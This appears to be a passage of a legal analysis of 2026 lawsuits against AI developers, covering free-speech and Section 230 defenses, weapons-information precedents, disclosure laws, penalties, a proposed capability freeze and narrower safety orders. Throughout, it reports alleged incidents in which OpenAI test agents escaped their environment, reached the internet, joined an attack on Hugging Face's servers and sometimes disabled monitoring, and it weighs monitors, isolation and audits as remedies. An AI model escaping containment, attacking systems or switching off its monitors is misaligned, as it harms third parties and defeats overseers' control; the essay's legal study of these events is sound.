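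The clinic's argument works better against a developer's right to speak than against a user's right to read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign sender had any rights. A person who asks a chatbot about a war or an election has a similar interest in receiving the answer. If chatbot output weren't speech, a state could apparently ban chatbots from criticizing its governor. Higher courts will therefore probably give chatbot output at least some First Amendment protection.

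AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says First Amendment protection for chatbot output would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the plaintiff would have to show that the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. ChatGPT's alleged instructions for operating a Glock wouldn't meet that test. The essay may overstate the effect somewhat, because false advertising, defamation and deliberate help with a crime each have their own rules. But a state that wants to punish OpenAI for giving accurate facts to a stranger would have a serious constitutional problem.

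Later cases haven't settled the matter. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over what its AI said about him, and a Delaware judge left the novel issues undecided in July, according to Claims Journal (2026). In the university shooting case, Chabba's widow has told the federal court in Florida that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

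### Section 230 and text the model writes

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that this term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

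On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two cases over Facebook advertisements that lured people into buying nearly worthless Chinese stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text. Seeborg held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta because, although the scammers had inspired the words, the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had spread the scammers' advertisements, and Seeborg dismissed the case.

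*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) recounts how the *Bouck* plaintiffs got around Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the lies. They still lost in June, because that argument made the case one about false statements in a securities sale, and a federal statute generally keeps plaintiffs from bringing such cases as class actions under state law.

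*Bouck* weakens chatbot developers' case for immunity under Section 230. Meta's tool improves a message that a scammer supplies, while ChatGPT may write a full page itself from one line that a user types. Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of an article on Section 230 (2026), by lawyers including one who has represented Character Technologies, acknowledges that courts are growing more reluctant to apply the statute when plaintiffs say that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content.

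Developers have a better argument for immunity when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, since another person supplied that text. They might also invoke the statute when a user tricks a model into producing something illegal. Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests that the law might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators". But the definition covers anyone responsible "in part", which includes a co-creator, so the developer would probably do better to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

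Section 230 is also a poor defense to a deception claim, because the claim concerns the company's own promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the makers of an anonymous messaging app had told users that they would unmask and ban bullies, but allegedly never did. The Ninth Circuit let the misrepresentation claims proceed, although it held that Section 230 barred the claim that the app was defective. A state's claim that OpenAI broke a promise to monitor its agents is even further from the statute's purpose, because it doesn't involve anything that anyone posted.

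Courts have also begun to read Section 230 narrowly in suits by state attorneys general. Massachusetts' highest court severely limited the statute, and perhaps eliminated it in that state, in a case against Meta over Instagram, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). A California judge tentatively ruled in February that TikTok must face the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

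Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal prosecutions, but that exception probably doesn't help a plaintiff who bases a civil suit on a federal crime. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that victims of terrorism couldn't use the exception to bring a civil claim based on criminal statutes. A UCL case built on the weapons statutes would face the same objection if the dangerous text came from someone other than the developer.

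### Instructions for dangerous acts

The government has rarely persuaded a court to stop someone from publishing technical information. It did so temporarily in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data about nuclear weapons even if a private person works it out.

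Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need enormous industrial resources, but thought it could help a medium-sized nation build a bomb sooner. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

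The case is useful to plaintiffs suing AI developers because it suggests that individually harmless public facts can be dangerous when assembled, which chatbots do extremely well. But Warren could rely on a statute that specifically covered this kind of information, and no comparable law covers everything a model might say about biology. His ruling was also preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it. The case is discouraging for the government too, because an order against one publisher achieves little once another has the same information.

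In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sought damages from Paladin, the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, for aiding and abetting the murders. James Perry had bought the book and followed many of its instructions when he killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him.

To get an early ruling on its free speech defense, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended to attract and help criminals and knew that some would use the book to plan murders. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment didn't protect a publisher who gave detailed help with that intent. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

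*Rice* does not threaten every chemistry textbook because it requires intent to help criminals. The court said that the Constitution may well protect a publisher that merely foresees, or even knows, that somebody could misuse its information. A developer's test showing that a model could help a poisoner proves only that the developer knew misuse was possible, and filters that block dangerous requests are evidence that it intended to prevent misuse. *Rice* would apply to a company that removed the filters and advertised its model to criminals.

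It may also fit a developer that keeps answering a user its employees know is planning an attack. The Supreme Court went further in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and upheld a federal ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. The challengers knew which groups they wanted to advise, but a chatbot developer seldom knows who is asking.

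*Bouck* suggests that a developer may not be able to stay ignorant by leaving the reading to software. Meta said that automated tools had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, and Seeborg replied impatiently that it couldn't claim ignorance just because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment, which seems right, particularly if the answer decides whether speech has constitutional protection.

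### Gun files and model weights

Computer code raises a further difficulty because it can both communicate an idea and make a machine do something. The latest dispute began in 2018, when New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to stop publishing files for 3D-printed guns to the state's residents. The attorney general relied on public nuisance and negligence law, the kind of general law that states now use against OpenAI. Months later, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who lacked a gun manufacturer's license.

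The Third Circuit ruled on the company's challenge in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She quoted a scholar's remark that nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank, even though robbing one may be the best way to teach someone how to do it. To decide whether code is covered, a judge has to consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything.

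Defense Distributed lost because it had listed file types without explaining what the files did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to add detail. The Third Circuit didn't decide whether gun files are protected speech. In April, it refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code has protection "without more". In September the Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so the request doesn't mean the Court will take the case.

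Krause's test matters most to developers that publish model weights. Weights look functional because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, and people download them mainly to run the model. But researchers also share weights to study them, and weights produce language, unlike a file for a pistol part. Given what happened to Defense Distributed, a developer would need to include evidence of those uses in its complaint.

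Even if weights have some protection, a regulator could still restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that software for breaking the encryption on DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the law was aimed at what the software did. A similar justification would apply to a rule about weights that anyone could use to attack power stations, but not to one about weights that produce unpopular opinions.

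Older cases about books and maps support the same conclusion. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable for a defective product. The court distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass. An AI system's explanation of how a toxin affects nerves resembles the encyclopedia, but a file it generates to run laboratory equipment that makes the toxin is much closer to the compass.

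### Company statements and compelled disclosure

Developers' statements about their own safety practices are speech too, but the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech. The Supreme Court made this the first step of its test in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Commercial speech is worth protecting mainly because it informs buyers, and a false advertisement misleads them. A seller can also check facts about its own product more easily than anyone else, and its incentive to advertise is strong enough that a rule against lying is unlikely to silence it.

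The Constitution protects some lies outside commerce. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. A developer accused of misleading the public in a research paper or a newspaper essay will therefore try to show that the statement was not commercial. Nike made that argument in *Kasky* and lost by one vote.

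The nonprofits' use of executives' warnings is much less vulnerable on free speech grounds. They want to use Dario Amodei's prediction of disaster as evidence of what Anthropic knew, not to punish him for making it. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment allows courts to consider speech as evidence of intent or motive.

A law that forces a company to speak is harder to defend than a ban on lying. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued three days before the law took effect, claiming among other things that it compelled speech. The case turns largely on how strictly a court reviews the law:

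- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, California would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

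Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to block the law, treating the summaries as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argued there in July that facts that help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

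The appeal could affect SB 53, California's frontier AI statute. SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because the safety framework it requires explains how a company judges catastrophic risk, which involves opinions on a contested subject, while the list of datasets required by AB 2013 is factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. Developers could argue that "catastrophic risk" is a similar category. California would answer that a framework describes the safety of a product, and that a company is free to choose what its framework says.

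If a court struck down SB 53's publication duty, plaintiffs would lose the clearest law to borrow for an unfair competition claim against a developer that ignores its own framework. They could still sue over any false statement the developer chose to make in its marketing.

### Which claims the defenses can defeat

| Claim | Free speech defense | Section 230 defense |
|---|---|---|
| Careless testing of agents inside the company | Very weak | Very weak |
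| False safety claim on a sales page | Very weak | Very weak |
| False safety claim in a research paper | Strong if the paper isn't commercial speech | Very weak |
| Failure to publish a safety framework | Unsettled | Very weak |
| Missing age checks or parental controls | Fairly weak | Fairly weak, but courts disagree |
| Accurate answers that a criminal misused | Strong, unless the developer meant to help or knew the user's plan | Weak, except for quoted text |
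| Publishing dangerous model weights | Unsettled | Weak for the developer, stronger for a website that hosts other people's models |
| Instructions for making weapons | Strong for general information, weak for knowing help with an attack | Weak, except for quoted text |

California's claim about the Hugging Face attack raises almost no speech issue. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, and under *Corley*, communicating with a computer is not speech. Krause added that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers from tort liability when defective code makes their products cause damage.

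The fact that OpenAI also makes a product that talks doesn't matter either. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials used a nuisance statute to close an adult bookstore where prostitution was taking place. The owners argued that the closure violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed because the statute was aimed at the prostitution and had nothing to do with the books.

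In their suit, the nonprofits can rely on *Arcara* when they object to systems that hack computers or escape control. But when they object to a future model because of what it might tell a would-be terrorist, they are asking the court to restrict information, and the developers can argue that the order would keep lawful information from millions of users.

Claims about weapons information raise the hardest speech questions because the words themselves make the answer dangerous. If a chatbot explains to a student why nerve agents are so deadly, a court would almost certainly protect the answer as ordinary science. Giving an anonymous user detailed help with making a nerve agent is far more dangerous, but under *Rice* the developer can still argue that it never intended to help a killer. That defense largely fails if an employee has read the user's plan to attack a train station and leaves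 the account open, even if the chatbot's words are exactly the same.

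## What a court could order

A plaintiff that overcomes these defenses can still win less than it hoped for, because the law lets private groups, state prosecutors and the FTC seek different remedies.

| Who sues | Orders to change conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Private plaintiff under the UCL | Yes | Restitution only |
| California Attorney General | Yes, including abatement of a nuisance | Civil penalties, restitution, surrender of profits |
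| Florida Attorney General | Yes | Civil penalties, damages, surrender of profits |
| FTC | Yes | Little for a first violation, with some exceptions |

### Money for victims and for the state

Restitution means giving back what the defendant took. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety claim might get part of the subscription price back. Hugging Face probably couldn't recover the cost of investigating the July attack through restitution, because OpenAI never received that money. Hugging Face would have to sue for damages under another law.

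The California Supreme Court made this distinction in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). A company would have earned a commission of more than $30 million if its client had won a South Korean military contract. It alleged that a competing bidder had won the contract through bribes and sexual favors, and sued for that bidder's profits. The court refused to award them because they had never belonged to the plaintiff.

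A statute that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general, unlike private plaintiffs, seek a wrongdoer's profits even if they belonged to no particular victim. Xinhua reports that California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The amount could be hard to prove, because OpenAI earned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face. The state might try to count subscriptions that OpenAI sold with misleading claims, or the money it saved by skipping precautions.

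Abatement can also be expensive, as it was for the lead paint companies and Meta. But the money pays to remove a continuing hazard, not to compensate anyone for past harm. In OpenAI's case the hazard is mostly the company's future testing, so an abatement order might look much like an ordinary injunction.

The FTC used to recover large sums by asking federal judges for injunctions that included refunds. One judge ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In that case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice, holding that the provision the FTC had relied on authorizes injunctions but not refunds.

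The FTC can still seek money for consumers when a company breaks one of its trade regulation rules. Otherwise it generally has to win an administrative case and then prove to a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A false claim on a sales page might meet that standard, but careless testing probably wouldn't.

The Federal Trade Commission has found other ways to penalize violations. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. Deletion suits a model built from data the company shouldn't have used, but is harder to justify when the developer tested its model carelessly.

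### Counting violations

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The statute doesn't define a violation, so the total depends mostly on what the judge counts:

| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the company allegedly admitted to the state but didn't disclose publicly | 53 | $132,500 |
| All alleged losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
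| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Users whom a safety claim misled (invented figure) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California seeks the penalty from each defendant, and it has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If both were liable for every violation, the totals would double. Even $400,000 would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, but $5 billion would be a significant one.

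This gives California a strong financial reason to press its deception claim. Careless testing produces a limited number of incidents, but a website can show the same misleading sentence to millions of people. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard misrepresentations, regardless of how many that person heard.

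Courts have since been flexible about how to calculate penalties. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld $6.8 million in penalties that a judge had calculated by the day, rather than for each of the many shoppers who had seen the retailer's misleading price comparisons.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), most of a large penalty survived an appeal. A trial judge found that the company had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively. The judge counted 275,195 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The Court of Appeal cut this to $302 million because the state hadn't shown what sales representatives said to doctors. California would similarly need evidence of how many people saw OpenAI's assurances, not just how many used ChatGPT.

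Judges must also consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the violations were, along with the defendant's wealth. The federal and state constitutions forbid excessive fines. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2005), the California Supreme Court said that courts should judge whether a fine is excessive by comparing it with the company's blame, the harm, the penalties under similar laws and the company's ability to pay. OpenAI could argue that $2.5 billion is far out of proportion if few readers relied on its statements. The state could answer that a company of OpenAI's size can afford it, although ability to pay is only one of the four factors.

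Florida's maximum is four times as high. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, so the same million misled users would produce a theoretical maximum of $10 billion.

### The freeze the nonprofits want

The nonprofits' complaint, filed by Platkin LLP, asks only for an injunction. As private plaintiffs under the UCL, the nonprofits can seek an order that protects the general public, not only themselves.

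According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs want the court to bar the five developers from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026, the day the suit was filed. The order would also bar the developers from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

#### Defining and measuring "more capable"

It is unclear whether each company would have its own limit or all would share one. Separate limits would preserve the lead of whichever company had the best model in November 2026. A shared limit would let the other companies keep improving until they reached it, but someone would have to identify the best model, which its developer might never have released.

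Capability also has many parts. Suppose an old model scores 80 on programming and 70 on biology, and a new one scores 85 and 60. If the tests count equally, the old model ranks higher, with an average of 75 against 72.5. If programming counts three times as much as biology, the new model ranks higher, with 78.75 against 77.5. A judge could choose the weights, but that choice would determine which products the companies could sell.

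Even one test can give an uncertain answer. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, its score on a similar set could easily differ by four points through chance alone. A company might also improve an existing model's results without further training, by giving it better tools or more time to work. The order would forbid developing a more capable model, not just selling one, so a company might find out that it had broken the order only after training and testing the model.

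A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to apply, because a company can calculate in advance how much it will use. But developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing power, so the limit would gradually stop working as a freeze.

The ban on AI research has similar problems. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make some training software run faster. The agent tries 50 changes overnight and recommends the best one, which the engineer adopts. The agent chose and ran the experiments, but a person set the goal and made the final decision. The nonprofits would have to say whether that is autonomous research. They would also have to say whether the ban covers work that is meant to make models easier to control but also makes them more capable.

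#### What *LabMD* requires

A court may throw out an order that lacks such details, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The FTC had ordered LabMD, the medical laboratory that exposed patient data, to maintain an information security program "reasonably designed" to protect that data. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but struck down the order because it didn't tell the company to stop any particular practice.

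The court imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of leaving out some precaution. Each side would bring an expert, and the experts would disagree about whether a reasonable program required that precaution. The judge would have to decide what the order meant while considering whether to punish LabMD for disobeying it. After several such hearings, the judge would in effect be running LabMD's security.

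*LabMD* doesn't bind California's courts, but they also refuse to punish a company for violating an unclear order. The first half of the freeze could cause the kind of fight the Eleventh Circuit described, with experts arguing over whether a model is more capable than an earlier one. A harsher order, such as "Train no new models," would be easier to enforce because it leaves much less to argue about, but it would be far harder to justify.

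#### Effect outside California

A California court can order a company based in the state to change what it does in other states, and most of the defendants are headquartered there. The defendants could argue that the UCL doesn't apply to work with no real connection to California, and might move some projects elsewhere to strengthen that argument.

They could also argue that the US Constitution doesn't let California regulate an industry for the whole country. The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of that limit in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. But that case was about sales inside California, and the freeze would also stop companies from building models for customers elsewhere.

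The order also wouldn't stop foreign developers. The Associated Press reports that President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. The defendants would surely argue that a freeze would give the lead to foreign companies that are no more careful.

#### Who would bear the cost

A judge doesn't have to stop everything that breaks the law. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy was dropping weapons into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without a required pollution permit. The US Supreme Court let the training continue while the Navy applied for one. Four years earlier, in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the Court had stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish, because Congress had clearly forbidden federal projects that would wipe out an endangered species. No statute forbids building a more capable AI model, so the developers'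 position is more like the Navy's.

The companies could point to lost medical and scientific benefits, and even quote the California Attorney General, whose complaint says AI has great potential to achieve scientific breakthroughs and guard against cyberattacks. They could also argue that a newer model may be safer than the one it replaces.

Delay makes the hardship worse. If a trial ended in late 2028, an order with a 2026 limit could force companies to withdraw products that customers had been using for nearly two years. The nonprofits could avoid this by seeking an injunction before trial, but a California judge who grants one must usually require the plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves wrong. The bond for a freeze on five large companies might be billions of dollars, though the attorney general wouldn't have to post one.

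#### The nonprofits' reply

The nonprofits would say the developers shouldn't get credit for the benefits of their systems, because they have no right to produce those benefits dangerously. If the developers have no reliable way to control their systems, as the complaint alleges, a court can't solve the problem by ordering better precautions, because adequate ones don't exist. Existing models would stay on sale, so customers would keep what they have now.

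The developers' statements also help the nonprofits. Companies regularly announce that a new model is their most capable yet, so they would struggle to argue that the phrase is meaningless. The Associated Press reports that some of their chief executives have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. A court order covering five companies would let them slow down without losing ground to one another, and without the kind of agreement between rivals that has led to an antitrust suit.

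These are good answers to some of the objections, particularly the claim that nobody can tell whether AI is advancing, but they don't give a judge a rule for close cases. The claim that no adequate precautions exist would also need strong proof, and the July attack is better evidence that OpenAI failed to use precautions it already had. Hetzscholdt finds the nonprofits' evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks their case for this injunction is considerably harder to make. A court that agreed could grant a narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents' hacking skills until a developer shows that its test machines are sealed.

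### Narrower safety orders

California has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop its alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. As Xinhua describes it, the request doesn't name particular safeguards. The complaint criticizes OpenAI's test environment, its monitoring and its lack of openness about incidents, so orders on isolation, monitoring and reporting would follow from the state's case, while an order for outside audits would go further.

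The state may not yet know exactly what to ask for. It complains that OpenAI has obstructed its efforts "to determine appropriate fixes". To survive an objection like LabMD's, though, the final order will have to be specific. The second column below gives invented examples:

| Measure | What an order might say | How it might have helped in July | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Don't test agents' hacking skills on any machine with a route to the internet, direct or indirect | Agents couldn't have used the package service to get out | The company may not know that a route exists |
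| Continuous monitoring | Run reasoning monitors throughout each test, with someone on duty who can stop it | OpenAI had such tools but wasn't using them | People may misread an alert |
| Incident reporting | Tell the state within 72 hours after any employee learns that an agent reached the internet without permission | The state would have known about the May escape weeks earlier | Nobody can report an escape that nobody has noticed |
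| Outside audits | Let an independent expert inspect the test systems every three months and report to the court | An auditor might have asked why the monitors were off | Conditions can change the day after an inspection |

These orders would be much easier to supervise than the freeze, because a judge could check a log to see whether a monitor was running and wouldn't have to decide how capable the model was. An order could also require OpenAI to keep the monitoring software on machines the agents can't reach, since the company found that some of its agents could disable monitoring.

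OpenAI would have trouble arguing that such precautions are pointless. After the attack, it wrote that it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests, KQED reports. It has since said it is building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

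OpenAI could argue that these changes make an injunction unnecessary. California courts generally won't forbid conduct that has stopped and probably won't happen again. But the changes are voluntary, like OpenAI's pause in training. The state could also argue that OpenAI had promised monitoring before July too.

OpenAI said that tighter security for training and evaluating models required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). It had also proposed that California adopt stricter requirements. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. An injunction against OpenAI alone would instead put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its rivals wouldn't have to pay for the precautions.

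Some plaintiffs, like Tamlyn Hunt in Hawaii, want a court to hold a company to standards it has already endorsed. The endorsement makes an order look fairer, but the standards can still be unclear. Hunt's demands in Scientific American included "protocols to protect Hawaii's unique cultural and natural resources", and it is hard to see how a judge would know whether OpenAI had complied.

California has a better starting point. When the state cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A court could also require the committee to approve dangerous tests, since a review just before release would come too late to prevent an attack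 like the one in July.

If a judge issued an injunction under the UCL and OpenAI intentionally violated it, the company would owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. One continuing violation would cost at most about $2.2 million a year, which might be cheaper than complying. The judge's power to hold the company in contempt is therefore an important deterrent.

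### How long FTC orders work

The FTC has more experience than anyone with orders of this kind, because it has settled dozens of data security cases. Wyndham settled in December 2015, a few months after losing its appeal. It paid no money, but agreed to maintain a security program for payment card data and have outsiders audit it every year for 20 years.

FTC data-security orders usually last twenty years. They typically require the company to put a named employee in charge of security, write down its risks and safeguards, and hire an independent assessor every two years. After *LabMD*, the FTC began to list specific safeguards in its orders, such as encryption or limits on who can see data, and to require senior executives to certify each year that their companies had complied.

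These orders matter most when a company breaks them, because the FTC can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. It usually can't collect a penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Facebook paid nothing when it accepted a 20-year privacy order in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

Facebook's experience also shows why audits can be unreliable. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program under the 2012 order and found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, and the assessment relied heavily on the company's own statements. An auditor of AI tests would need direct access to the machines and logs, and a court could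 reduce the conflict of interest if it chose the auditor.

AI can change a lot over a twenty-year order. An order that names today's monitoring tools could be useless by 2030, but one that only requires "effective monitoring" could be challenged as too vague, as in *LabMD*. A court could set specific duties and review them every year, since California judges can change an injunction when the facts change. The FTC can also revise its own orders, but new commissioners can cancel them, as happened in Rytr's case.
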